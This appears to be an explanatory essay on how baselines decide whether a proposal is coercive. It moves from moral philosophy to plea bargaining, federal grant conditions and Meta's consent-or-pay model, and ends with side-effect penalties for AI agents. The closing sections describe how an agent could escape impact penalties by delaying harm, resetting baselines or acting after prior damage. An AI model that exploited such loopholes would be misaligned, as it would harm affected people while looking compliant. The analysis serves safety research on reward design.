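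P may also be able to avoid coercing Q, under the second concept, by waiting. What counts as unacceptable depends on how Q sees it. Garnett accepts that a poor man who has sincerely come to value a life of struggle is therefore not coerced by an offer for his kidney, because he no longer dreads refusing. Suppose that over several dry years Q comes to find living at 2 tolerable. Q might still bring in P's harvest to get back to 6, as people take jobs to improve lives they can already bear. By Garnett's conditions Q would then be acting freely, even though P made Q's life what it is.

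### If all property coerces

Hale (1923) avoided moral baselines more radically. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, he argued that property is coercive, in response to economists who thought that a market without government interference was free of coercion. He reasoned that if owners coerce people by setting terms for the use of a factory, workers also coerce owners by withholding their labour. He did not mean either claim as a criticism. He argued that if the state took over the factory, it would transfer the power to coerce to different people without changing the total.

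On Hale's view, P coerces Q by buying the water and setting terms for it. But the previous owner also coerced Q, by refusing water to anyone who did not pay, and Q coerces P by refusing to bring in the harvest without pay. P's purchase moved some coercive power from one owner to another. Hale could describe each step of the manipulation accurately but could not say that Q was more coerced at the end than at the beginning.

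Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?*, calls this problem "baseline nihilism". He argues that Hale did compare people's situations with how they would fare under other possible arrangements of property. Every arrangement leaves someone with fewer options than some other arrangement would, so by this measure there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea. The comparison also can't be used to criticise anything in particular. Zwolinski thinks that Hale's recent admirers want to condemn markets as coercive while also saying that regulation is no worse because everything is coercive, and that they can't consistently do both.

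To identify coercion without mentioning rights, he asks only whether one person restricts another's options by using power that an institution backs. He then grades its importance by three factors:

- how important the lost options are;
- what alternatives remain;
- how directly one person controls another, from forced labour at one extreme to the remote effects of somebody's fence at the other.

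An employer who makes workers give up their right to a jury trial falls somewhere between a company town, which does badly on every criterion, and a competitive market with a safety net. The employer's exact position depends partly on how many other employers do the same.

P's control of the water looks much like an employer's control of a company town. Q needs the water, can't buy it elsewhere, and has to work when P says so. P first left Q with nothing better, which gave its proposal a more favorable classification under the expected baseline. By Zwolinski's factors, however, that step makes the coercion more serious because it removes Q's alternatives.

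Taken literally, however, his definition leaves out wrongful worsening that no institution backs. It covers P's lawful purchase but not the cutting of the pipe. A reader of Zwolinski's summary of the paper pointed out that a bandit who says "your money or your life" coerces people even when every institution opposes him. Zwolinski treats mugging as a clear case of serious coercion, so he presumably would not want to exclude such cases. He could drop the reference to institutions, but he would then need another way to decide which of the many restrictions people place on each other the definition should cover.

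### The farmer and the plumber

The table assumes that Q finds life at 2 unbearable and that nobody else can supply water or mend the pipe. It includes the plumber because an account that treats him just like P does not identify anything wrong with manipulation in particular.

| Account | P cut the pipe | P bought up the water | P ended the free supply | The plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |
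| Anderson | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces, unless Q is to blame for the well | Probably does not coerce |
| Lovett | Subordinates Q | Subordinates Q | Subordinates Q, unless Q waived the claim | Unclear |
| Garnett, coercion as a wrong | Coerces | Coerces only if Q has a right to the water | Coerces only if P owed Q notice or more water | Does not coerce |
| Garnett, coercion as a bad | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |
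| Zwolinski | Serious, if the definition covers it | Serious | Serious | Somewhat less serious |

Created dependence is difficult for Lovett for much the same reason as for Anderson. Lovett holds that people can waive their claim not to be under someone's power, as students do when they join a class, provided that they have decent alternatives at the time. Q met this condition, because the well still worked when P's free water first arrived. Lovett adds that the waiver is never permanent, so Q can withdraw it, but by the time Q has a reason to, the well has filled with silt and Q depends on P's water.

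On Lovett's account, it is unclear whether the plumber coerces Q, because he has power over Q but has done little to create it. His offer is respectable, so he takes no risk in making it and gains no power by having made it. But Lovett thinks an inventor wrongs a dying patient, as a mugger would, by offering the cure only if the patient beats up a rival, even though the inventor did not cause the disease. Perhaps the difference is that the plumber asks for something reasonable, but then Lovett needs a view about fair terms, as Frankfurt did.

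### Where a comparison comes back

Anderson says an advantage of his approach is that it needs no baseline. This seems right for guns and prison cells, since we don't need to know what someone in handcuffs expected or deserved to see that he can't do much. It is more doubtful for goods that people buy. Anderson argues that competition usually prevents economic coercion because a seller with rivals can hardly restrict people's access to a good on terms in line with its "true, underlying costs". But this measures P's terms against a price that has a good deal to do with fairness. If the standard is that Q can have water at cost, P constrains Q by asking for the harvest as well, but P would constrain nobody if the standard were whatever the owner chose to charge.

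Lovett's idea of power also compares what Q does when P tries to influence Q with what Q would do otherwise, but this comparison is much less useful to a manipulator. When P cuts the pipe, P lowers Q's prospects, which helps P if we judge the later proposal by those prospects. But the damage also makes Q far more likely to do as P asks, so by Lovett's measure it increases P's power rather than making it look smaller.

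Feinberg and Garnett need a threshold for how bad refusing must be before Q has no "acceptable alternative", and so no real choice. This threshold stays the same when P cuts the pipe, unless Q's own standards change, so P can't make an unacceptable life acceptable just by making Q live it for a week.

But a floor protects only people who are near it. Suppose Q is rich and stands at 100, and a life at 20 would still be comfortable. P wrongfully reduces Q to 30, then offers to restore everything if Q does a task that would leave Q 40 worse off. Q will end at 60 by accepting or 30 by refusing, both well above the floor. By Garnett's second concept, Q isn't coerced, just as the traveller wasn't coerced over his necktie. But P has taken 70 from Q and demanded 40 for its return, and we can't explain what is wrong with that without referring to Q's original position at 100.

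## Prosecutors, governments and platforms that set the options

Courts also need a baseline when they judge a bargain, and sometimes the same party has set both the baseline and the terms. A prosecutor decides what to charge someone with, and then what the person must do to have the charge dropped. A government stops paying a grant and then sets conditions for resuming it. Judges rarely cite a theory of coercion in such cases, but their reasoning usually resembles one.

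### A life sentence for a forged cheque

A grand jury in Fayette County, Kentucky, charged Paul Lewis Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30, an offence that carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If Hayes insisted on a trial, the prosecutor would ask the grand jury to charge him under the state's Habitual Criminal Act. Hayes had two earlier felony convictions, so a third would mean a mandatory life sentence under the Act. He refused to plead guilty, the grand jury charged him under the Act, and a trial jury convicted him. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the US Supreme Court let the life sentence stand by five votes to four.

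An appeals court had earlier ruled for Hayes, partly because it thought a prosecutor may offer concessions on charges he has already brought but may not threaten to bring worse ones. The expected baseline supports the same distinction. Hayes faced two to ten years before the prosecutor made his threat, so a life sentence would leave him far below the baseline. If the prosecutor had charged him as a habitual criminal from the start, Hayes could have expected a life sentence, and five years would have been an offer.

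| | Charge before the bargaining | If Hayes pleads guilty | If a jury convicts him |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Forgery, 2 to 10 years | 5 years recommended | Life |
| The other order | Forgery as a habitual criminal, life | 5 years recommended | Life |

Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, said the two orders were no different in practice. Prosecutors may trade away charges they have already brought, so he saw no reason to stop this prosecutor from announcing a charge before bringing it. He therefore allowed both orders, whereas philosophers who notice that the order makes no difference to Q usually conclude that P is coercing Q either way.

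Stewart had to deal with earlier rulings in which the Court forbade judges and prosecutors to retaliate against defendants who appealed. He thought that plea bargaining contains "no such element of punishment or retaliation" as long as the accused may accept or reject the offer. Freedom to refuse can't be enough by itself, since a robber's victim may also refuse. A better reason is that the evidence fully justified the heavier charge, and American prosecutors may generally choose among the charges that the evidence supports. So Hayes could refuse and end up no worse off than the prosecutor was entitled to leave him.

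This is the moral baseline with law in place of morality, and Wertheimer's theory supports the same conclusion. The legal baseline also has the weakness we saw when P bought up the water fairly, because it is set at the lowest level at which P may leave Q. Kentucky's legislature had set that level very low. Under the law as it later amended it, Hayes would have faced at most an indeterminate term of ten to twenty years.

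Justice Powell, dissenting, asked whether the prosecutor might reasonably have brought the heavier charge at the start, when he already knew about Hayes's earlier convictions. Hayes had committed the first offence at 17 and received probation for the second. Powell inferred that the prosecutor himself had thought a life sentence unreasonable. The prosecutor admitted that he changed course only because Hayes wanted a trial. This comes close to Elhauge's idea of a contrived threat, since a prosecutor with no plea to gain would have left the charge as it was.

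Powell said that in theory he would also condemn a prosecutor who brought the heavier charge on the first day to discourage a trial, but he thought courts could hardly ever review such a decision. Courts applying his test would therefore stop a prosecutor who added the heavier charge late and admitted why, but not one who brought it at the start for the same reason without saying so.

Justice Blackmun, in a separate dissent, wanted to hold the prosecution to the charge it was "originally content to bring", in effect fixing the expected baseline on the day of the first charge. He recognized that an aggressive prosecutor might respond by bringing the heaviest charge first in every case, leaving defendants with higher bail and a worse bargaining position. Prosecutors could still manipulate the baseline this way, but Blackmun preferred the rule because they would have to choose the charge before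 learning whether a particular defendant would plead guilty, and the public could see what they were charging people with.

### Giving up a right for a benefit

Outside criminal procedure, the Supreme Court looks more closely at deals in which people give up a right in return for something. Its doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, roughly stated, limits when a government may require people to surrender a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one it has no duty to provide. Levine, Nash and Schapiro, in *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure*, criticise the Court for declining to apply this doctrine to the rights of people accused of crimes.

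The main argument against the doctrine is that whoever may refuse a benefit altogether may also grant it on conditions. Baker's *The Prices of Rights* traces this argument to judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a dismissed policeman might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had no constitutional right to be a policeman. A related argument treats the condition as part of a bargain, so anyone who accepts the benefit with its condition must be better off than if the government provided nothing. Baker notes that critics reply that refusing a benefit conditionally differs in kind from refusing it to everyone. For example, a city may close a park, but it may not open the park only to the mayor's supporters.

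The bargain argument uses something like an absence baseline, which makes nearly every conditional benefit an offer. In *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, Simons (1989) proposes that courts examine a pure threat as strictly as a direct penalty on a constitutional right, and a pure offer less strictly. If courts did this, the choice of baseline would affect how strictly they examined a condition, and a government would have the same reason as any other proposer to make its threats look like offers.

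In *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, Sullivan doubts that courts can tell threats from offers. Calling a proposal a threat requires some reason to think the recipient is entitled to expect better. But the American constitution requires hardly any welfare payments, subsidies or tax breaks, and permits most of them, so she finds no normal or moral course of events to measure from. Alexander called these possible starting points "constitutionally optional baselines". A legislature may choose any of them without giving anybody a valid constitutional complaint.

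### Kreimer's three baselines

In *Allocational Sanctions*, the American legal scholar Seth Kreimer (1984) applied Nozick's distinction to government benefits and proposed three baselines: history, equality and prediction. Suppose a city gives each of its theatres $10,000 a year. One theatre stages a satire about the mayor, and the city announces that it will now pay only theatres that submit their scripts for approval.

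- *History* compares the proposal with what the recipient got before. The theatre used to get $10,000, so the city is making a threat.
- *Equality* compares the recipient with others in the same position. If other theatres get $10,000 and this one gets nothing, the city is penalising it.
- *Prediction* asks what the government would do if it could not attach the condition. If the city would go on paying, its proposal is a threat, and if it would end the scheme, the proposal is an offer.

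The history baseline is a version of the expected baseline, and the city can shift it by waiting. If the city cancels all the grants and starts a new scheme two years later, the theatre has no recent grant to use as a baseline. The city could also make every grant expire after twelve months, so that no theatre could count on the next one.

The city can shift the equality baseline by redrawing the group. It might pay only for "family theatre" and describe the satire as something else. Sullivan gives a real case in which the result depended on the group. American public insurance paid the costs of childbirth for poor women but not the costs of abortion, and the Supreme Court found that this did not penalise the right to abortion it then recognised. The women were no worse off than with no funding at all, but worse off than if the programme had covered all their medical needs.

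The council could move the prediction baseline too, though this looks harder because that baseline depends on what the city would really do. It could pass a rule that ends the whole scheme if a court ever strikes out the condition. The prediction would then be that nobody gets a grant without the condition, so the demand for scripts would count as an offer. To detect this, we have to ask whether the council would have passed the rule if it had nothing to gain from it. This takes the comparison back a step further than Kreimer's question does.

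Baker's own theory suggests an equality baseline that is harder to shift. She studied 23 Supreme Court cases about conditions on public assistance and found a pattern the judges had not stated. The Court declined to defer to the legislature only when a condition made it more expensive for people who could not earn a living to exercise a right than for similar people who could. To shift this baseline, a welfare agency would have to make the right more expensive for working people too.

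Sullivan would stop asking whether conditions on government benefits are coercive and look instead at how they redistribute power between the state and its citizens. In her view, a condition does more harm when the government has displaced private providers of the benefit. She argues that a government whose public hospitals have largely replaced private ones should not be free to ban abortions there, even abortions that patients pay for themselves. The farmer whose well silted up while P supplied free water could make much the same complaint.

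### Highway money and Medicaid

In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold part of the federal highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. A state that refused would lose only 5 per cent of the money from certain highway programmes, and the Court thought this fell short of "the point at which pressure turns into compulsion". The Court did not decide whether Congress could have imposed a national drinking age directly.

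Under the history baseline, Congress had made a threat, since South Dakota would otherwise have received the full amount. To decide whether this was coercion, the Court instead asked how hard it would be for the state to refuse. That makes *Dole* closest to Feinberg's view that coercion depends on how much pressure the options put on the person choosing.

Justice O'Connor dissented on other grounds. In a passage reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, she wrote that Congress may require the highways it pays for to be safe, but may not use highway money to change a state's rules in other areas of life because of a remote connection to highways. Sullivan thinks this sort of test generally works badly, because legislators often package unrelated things together and a closely related condition can put as much pressure on a right as an unrelated one.

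A much larger sum was at stake in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the health programme that the federal government and the states fund jointly, to cover nearly all low-income adults. A state that declined could lose all its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money.

| | *Dole* | *NFIB* |
|---|---|---|
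| What Congress wanted | A drinking age of 21 | Medicaid for nearly all adults on low incomes |
| What a state could lose by refusing | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Size of the loss | Under half of 1% of South Dakota's budget | Over 10% of an average state's budget |
| Result | Constitutional | Congress may not take the existing funds |

According to the American Inns of Court, Medicaid accounted for over a fifth of the average state's total budget, and the federal government paid between 50 and 83 per cent of its cost. Chief Justice Roberts called the threatened loss of this funding "a gun to the head". He did not say how small a loss would have been acceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out that few federal programmes are nearly as large as Medicaid, so the ruling might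 have little effect on other programmes.

Roberts's argument also depended on which funds were threatened. Congress may decide how states spend the money it gives them, so it could attach whatever rules it liked to the new funds. But taking away the old funds would not affect how states spent the new ones. In the extracts printed by the UNC School of Government, the states complain that the threat served only to force unwilling states into the expansion, and Roberts agrees. He therefore combined a test of pressure with the history baseline, under which a state could count on the money it already had.

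The original Medicaid law reserved to Congress the right to amend or repeal any part of the programme. This provision resembles the card that P attached to the first delivery of free water, warning that the supply might stop. Roberts answered that states which accepted ordinary amendments could not have foreseen a change this large. The states had also built laws and administrations around the programme over several decades, and had come to rely on it as Q had on the free water.

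Justice Ginsburg, who dissented on this point, argued that Congress could have got around the ruling by repealing Medicaid entirely and then enacting a larger programme, with the expansion as one of its terms. Every state would then have started with no Medicaid funding, and all the money on offer would have been new. She thought it pointless to require Congress to take these steps. Roberts replied that this would not be easy, because repeal would open every feature of Medicaid to political dispute.

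The repeal and re-enactment that Ginsburg said Congress could use would be baseline manipulation in two votes. Roberts's reply shows that Congress would have trouble doing this to Medicaid, but gives no reason in principle why it wouldn't turn the threat into an offer. The reply also gives little protection to states that depend on a small programme, which Congress could end without much opposition, or on one that expires every few years anyway.

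The Court's remedy let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds. By 2025 forty states had joined and ten had not, although the federal government was paying 90 per cent of the cost for the newly covered adults. Those ten would probably have joined if refusing had also put their existing funds at risk.

### Berman's account without baselines

Mitchell Berman, whose test for threats Anderson adapted, thinks courts use the wrong concept when they ask how hard a condition is to refuse. He set out his alternative in "Coercion Without Baselines" (2001), then restated it and applied it to Medicaid in *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA* (2012), shortly before the Court ruled.

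Berman treats coercion as the wrong of putting improper pressure on someone, and compulsion as a condition that may excuse the person under pressure. In one of his cases, a law student with heavy debts takes her only job offer even though she objects to the firm's clients. She can say she was compelled, but nobody coerced her. In another, a thug threatens a man with moderate violence and gets his briefcase, which happens to hold the family's savings. The thug coerced him, but the man's wife may fairly say that he should have run or resisted.

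Berman thinks that compulsion can't be what makes a condition unconstitutional, because governments often compel people legitimately. He agrees that the states had no realistic choice about Medicaid but does not think this decides whether the condition was constitutional. For him, that depends on whether the government would act wrongly by carrying out its threat. It might, even if the state has no right to the money, because the government's reason for withholding it may be bad. He proposes that a government must not treat people who hold a right "less well than it otherwise would" in order to punish them for using it or to discourage others from using it.

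Applied to Medicaid, the argument starts from states' constitutional right not to spend their own money as Congress orders. A state that declined the expansion was still willing to pay its share for, say, disabled patients. Its refusal to pay for a different group gave Congress no legitimate reason to stop paying the federal share for those patients, so cutting those funds could only be meant to punish the state or warn other states. Berman thought Congress's further aim of getting more people insured might justify the wrong but would not stop it from being one.

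A reply on the blog Balkinization (2012) objects that the concept of coercion isn't needed here. It argues that if the government may not withhold a benefit because of someone's speech, the reason is what the First Amendment means, and the answer might differ for another right. It also warns that the argument would upset the way federal and state governments have shared programmes since the New Deal. In *More on Unconstitutional Conditions and the ACA*, Berman (2012) denies that he is reviving an old doctrine that Congress may never buy what it cannot command. He notes that every conditional offer sets one consequence for accepting and another for refusing. He objects to punishing refusal, so on his view Congress may still pay states to do what it couldn't order.

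The account is not quite free of baselines, despite the 2001 title. "Less well than it otherwise would" compares what the government does with what it would have done without the bad reason, which is close to Kreimer's prediction. But this comparison is hard to manipulate. If a government cancels a grant to make the recipient give up a right, the cancellation is already wrong, and offering the money back on the same condition doesn't undo the wrong.

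It would also condemn the prosecutor in Hayes's case, who raised the charge to discourage a trial. If we extend it from constitutional rights to Q's right to decline the work, it would probably also condemn P for refusing to sell spare water at the old price unless Q brings in the harvest. An employer has an ordinary reason not to pay people who decline to work, since wages are the price of the work, but P has no such reason to keep water that P doesn't need.

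### Research grants stopped and restored

In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts with Columbia University, saying it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. In July Columbia agreed to pay $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle employment claims. It also accepted an outside monitor and agreed to hand over admissions data. The government agreed to restore most of the grants. Brown, Cornell and Northwestern reached deals later in the year. In April Harvard had rejected demands that included changes to its governance, hiring and admissions, and the administration froze about $2.2 billion of its grants the same day.

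The government was making offers if the baseline is the day before each deal. Columbia had already lost its grant money by then, and signing brought most of it back. But if the baseline is February 2025, before the grants were cut, the government was asking Columbia to pay for the return of its own grants.

The government had more to say in its defense than P does in the pipe case. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars institutions that take federal money from discriminating by race or national origin, and lets agencies cut off funding to those that do. The administration argued that Harvard and Columbia had broken this law, that agencies may end grants that no longer serve their priorities, and that the money could go to others. On this view, the universities resemble the man in the editor's second car case, who had stolen the car that P took back. Columbia, which admitted no wrongdoing,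 said its agreement protected its control over teaching, hiring and admissions.

Critics answer that a condition on a grant can be unlawful even if nobody is owed the grant. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Mitchell Berman on Conditional Federal Grants and the Constitution* (2025) sets out this argument, which Berman himself made in the Washington Post. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Denying U.S. institutions federal funds for not complying with the president's agenda* summarises his charge that the administration was using federal money as leverage, and calls the practice "extortionate". Critics also point to Title VI, which requires an agency to try to secure compliance, hold a hearing, make a finding on the record and report to Congress before it cuts off funds for discrimination.

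If a university has discriminated, it may have no claim to the money, and the moral baseline is low. If it hasn't, the baseline is the funding it had before the cut. The hearing keeps the baseline at the old level until someone has decided whether the university discriminated, so the government can't lower it just by making the accusation.

Courts reached different results in 2025, partly because they were answering different questions. In June a federal judge in New York dismissed two unions' challenge to cuts in Columbia's federal funding, because Columbia had not sued and the unions lacked standing. In August, in a case about health research grants, the Supreme Court ruled that claims to recover cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. A university that has to wait for damages may spend years without its grants, which makes a quick settlement more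 attractive.

In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She accepted that Harvard should have done more about antisemitism, but found little connection between antisemitism and the research the government had stopped funding. She held that the funding freeze was retaliation for protected speech and that the government had ignored the Title VI procedure. In November Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred similar cuts at the University of California, where the government had suspended $584 million of UCLA's grants and proposed a settlement of more than $1 billion. The government appealed against the Harvard ruling in December.

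Both judges looked at why the government had stopped the money, so their reasoning is closest to Berman's. That reasoning doesn't establish that the deals with other universities are void. In May 2025, two months after the cuts to Columbia, the civil rights office of the US health department announced that it had found Columbia in violation of Title VI. No court had found that the universities that signed broke the law or that the government coerced them, and a university that has signed has good reason not to ask a court whether it was coerced.

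### Paying not to be tracked

European data protection law lets a company rely on people's consent only if they give it freely, which means, among other things, that they can refuse "without detriment". A detriment is a loss compared with something, so applying this law also requires a baseline.

Until November 2023, Meta's European users paid nothing for Facebook and Instagram, and Meta used data about them to choose their advertisements. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice said that users must be able to refuse this tracking without giving up the service, and that Meta must offer those who refused an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta responded in November by asking users either to consent to tracking or to pay €9.99 a month (€12.99 on a phone).

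Suppose that Facebook without tracking is worth 10 to a user who dislikes tracking, that tracking lowers this value by 2, and that paying the fee lowers it by 4. Before Meta introduced the fee, she was tracked and got 8. Now she gets 8 if she consents to tracking, 6 if she pays and 0 if she leaves. Against the expected baseline of 8, Meta has taken nothing from her and has added an option she doesn't want. But if she is entitled to the service without tracking, her baseline is 10, and both of Meta's options leave her worse off.

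A right not to be tracked doesn't settle which of these is correct. Meta could respect that right by refusing to serve her at all, and most people think nobody has a right to a free social network. So the dispute was about what Meta must offer someone who refuses both to pay and to be tracked.

In an opinion of April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they give users only a choice between tracking and a fee. It told platforms to consider adding a free option without behavioural advertising, for instance one with advertisements based on the topic of the page. It also told regulators to look at how much people depend on a service, whether their friends and contacts keep them there, and how much power the company has over them. These factors are close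 to Anderson's and Zwolinski's concern with power and alternatives. They also explain why the board confined its opinion to large platforms, since a reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can usually find another.

The European Commission went further in April 2025 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. It fined Meta €200 million because, from March to November 2024, Meta had not offered users an otherwise equivalent version that used less of their data. Meta said the Commission was forcing it to change its business model and offer an inferior service, and it challenged the decision in court. Meta could also point out that the Court of Justice had expressly allowed a fee.

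A required third option fixes the baseline by rule. Suppose the free version with less personalized advertising is worth 9 to our user. She can then refuse tracking and still get 9, whether Meta charges €10 or €100 for the version without advertisements, so Meta can no longer make consent more attractive by raising the fee. Because the legislature had already chosen the comparison, the Commission didn't need to decide what Meta morally owed her or how she would have fared if Facebook had never existed.

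Meta could still try to make the third option worse. In November 2024 it introduced a free version with less personalized advertising, but it included ad breaks that users could not skip. If the breaks make this version worse for our user by 2, she is at 7, below the 8 she gets by consenting. The law guards against this by requiring the less personalized version to be equivalent to the one for users who consent, except for what the company can't provide without the data. This is Kreimer's equality baseline, with users who consent as the comparison group.

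In December 2025 the Commission said Meta had committed to giving users a new choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how the new choice worked. Under the equality rule, it could object if Meta made the second version worse than the first. But if Meta put more advertisements into both, the two would remain equivalent and every user would be worse off.

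## Baselines written into artificial agents

The Digital Markets Act specifies the baseline that Meta's offers are compared with. Researchers who write formal definitions for AI systems must also specify a baseline, because a formula must include one. A few of these definitions concern coercion. Others concern side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes to the world while doing a task, but their baselines closely resemble those that philosophers have proposed for threats.

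### The options a person starts with

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. In the model, the resources a person can get, their own characteristics (such as eyesight or literacy) and the society they live in together determine the set of lives they could lead.

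In this model, P coerces Q by using force or by threatening to replace Q's initial set of options with one that Q regards as worse in some respect, when P has no independent right to do so. Anyone who can change Q's resources, characteristics or society can therefore change the initial set, which is the reference point. The model covers only the moment when a person interacts with an AI system. London and Heidari say the choice of time span matters ethically but leave it open.

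In the case of the cut pipe, whether P's proposal counts as assistance depends on when the interaction begins. If it begins before the cut, Q's initial options include a farm with water, and P takes that option away. If it begins a week after the cut, Q's only option is life at 2, and P's proposal adds life at 6. The model classes an interaction as assistance if it adds a life that the person strictly prefers and either preserves the best lives already open to them or replaces those with equally good ones. With the later start, P's proposal therefore counts as assistance, provided that the deal makes nothing Q cares about worse.

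London and Heidari's own examples suggest a longer time span. Ransomware locks someone's files and demands a fee to unlock them. The files are already locked when the demand appears, so paying improves the victim's position. London and Heidari count this as coercion, which fits their definition only if the victim's initial options are those from before the ransomware ran.

They also think a firm could coerce job seekers by demanding sensitive data in return for access to vacancies that have moved online. Someone who starts looking for work after the move has never had free access, so refusing leaves her no worse off than she was. The firm may also have a right to set its own terms. To show that it coerces her, we would need to compare her position with that of job seekers before the move and argue that the firm has no such right.

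The definition also requires a coercive threat to both worsen Q's initial options and go beyond P's rights, so a threat that fails either condition isn't coercive. Nozick's rule was stricter, since to avoid coercing Q, P had to lower both what Q could expect and what P owed Q. Under this definition, as under Garnett's moral one, P can threaten to buy up the water without coercing Q if P is entitled to buy it.

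London and Heidari intend these criteria to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They do not intend anyone to automate the criteria at present, so people still choose the time span case by case.

### Three baselines for side effects

Agents can compute the comparison proposed by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, at least in small simulated worlds. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. A robot that gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. To discourage this, they changed what the agent receives at each step to

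reward − β × (deviation from the baseline),

where β sets how much side effects matter. They compared three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction from the start*: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- *Inaction from the latest step*: the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until its last step, and had then done nothing.

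The first is like a baseline fixed at last year's level, under which a stranger's offer to bring water in a drought counted as a threat. The second is close to the absence baseline, and the third is close to the expected baseline.

They measured deviation with relative reachability, which calculates how much harder each possible state of the world is for the agent to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages the losses. They tested the combinations on grids of squares. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off.

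| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the person | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Inaction from the latest step | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase |

These results are for the version of relative reachability that also counts the time needed to reach a state. The agent takes the sushi because nobody can restore the starting state once the person has eaten it. On a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

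The agent puts the vase back because the vase would have broken without the agent. The robber who had once rescued Q escapes blame under the absence baseline for a similar reason. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the latest step onward, which avoided both mistakes.

### When the first penalty covers the harm

A baseline that assumes the agent does nothing from the latest step onward looks easy to manipulate, because it includes the effects of whatever the agent did earlier. Suppose P is an artificial agent that is penalized by the amount Q's score falls below the baseline. P cuts the pipe at step one, then mends it at step two in return for the harvest.

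| Baseline | Penalty after the cut (Q at 2) | Penalty after the sale (Q at 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Inaction from the latest step | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0, since Q would otherwise be at 2 |

Under the third baseline, P incurs no penalty for the sale but has already incurred 8 points for the cut. If the harvest is worth 3 to P and each penalty point lowers P's payoff by 1, P won't cut the pipe. Because the penalty applies to every step and not only to the proposal, P can't avoid it by doing the damage first.

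P can avoid the penalty if the harm comes later than the action that causes it. Suppose P loosens a joint on Monday and the pipe bursts on Tuesday. On Monday Q is still at 10, so P incurs no penalty. On Tuesday Q falls to 2, but P does nothing that day, which is what the baseline assumes, so P again incurs no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing forecasts, which they call inaction rollouts. On Monday, the agent predicts what will happen if it does nothing more, both with the joint loosened and with the joint intact. The first forecast ends at 2 and the second at 10, so P is penalized for the burst before it happens. The fix depends on how good the forecasts are and how far ahead they extend. An earlier method compared the two forecasts at a single later time, so it missed any harm that came after that time.

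Even when P receives the right penalty at step one, it may have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post under Krakovna's screen name, gives a more serious example. A car that has accelerated will hit a pedestrian at a red light if it does nothing. It has already been penalized for the collision, and would probably be penalized again for braking.

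P faces similar incentives once the pipe is cut. The penalty at step two depends on the baseline and on whether the formula counts only losses or any change:

| What P does at step two | Inaction from the start | Latest step, losses only | Latest step, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mends the pipe for free (Q at 10) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Mends it for the harvest (Q at 6) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaves it broken (Q at 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

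Only a baseline of inaction from the start gives P a reason to mend the pipe for free. If the formula penalises any change from the latest step, P gets the largest penalty for doing what it ought to do. Delayed effects like the broken vase led Krakovna and colleagues to reverse their earlier preference in 2020 and recommend the baseline of inaction from the start.

That again allows an agent to rescue a vase and then let it break. Vika proposes rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact, instead of only at the moment of rescue. Where designers can't do this, she suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. Restarting would help P. If P's task is to get the harvest in, the baseline restarts with Q at 6, and P is no longer penalized for the 4 that Q is still missing.

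Returning to a world without the agent can also hurt people who have adapted to its influence. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, warn that reversing an old change may do severe harm if people have since made decisions that rely on it. The farmer who let the well silt up is an example. An agent that stopped the free water to undo its influence would leave Q at 2, not 10.

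### Harm that none of the penalties count

All three baselines begin when the agent is switched on. If a company cuts Q's pipe and then switches on an agent to sell repairs, Q is already at 2 in the starting state and in both versions of inaction. The agent can therefore sell Q the repair in exchange for the harvest without any penalty.

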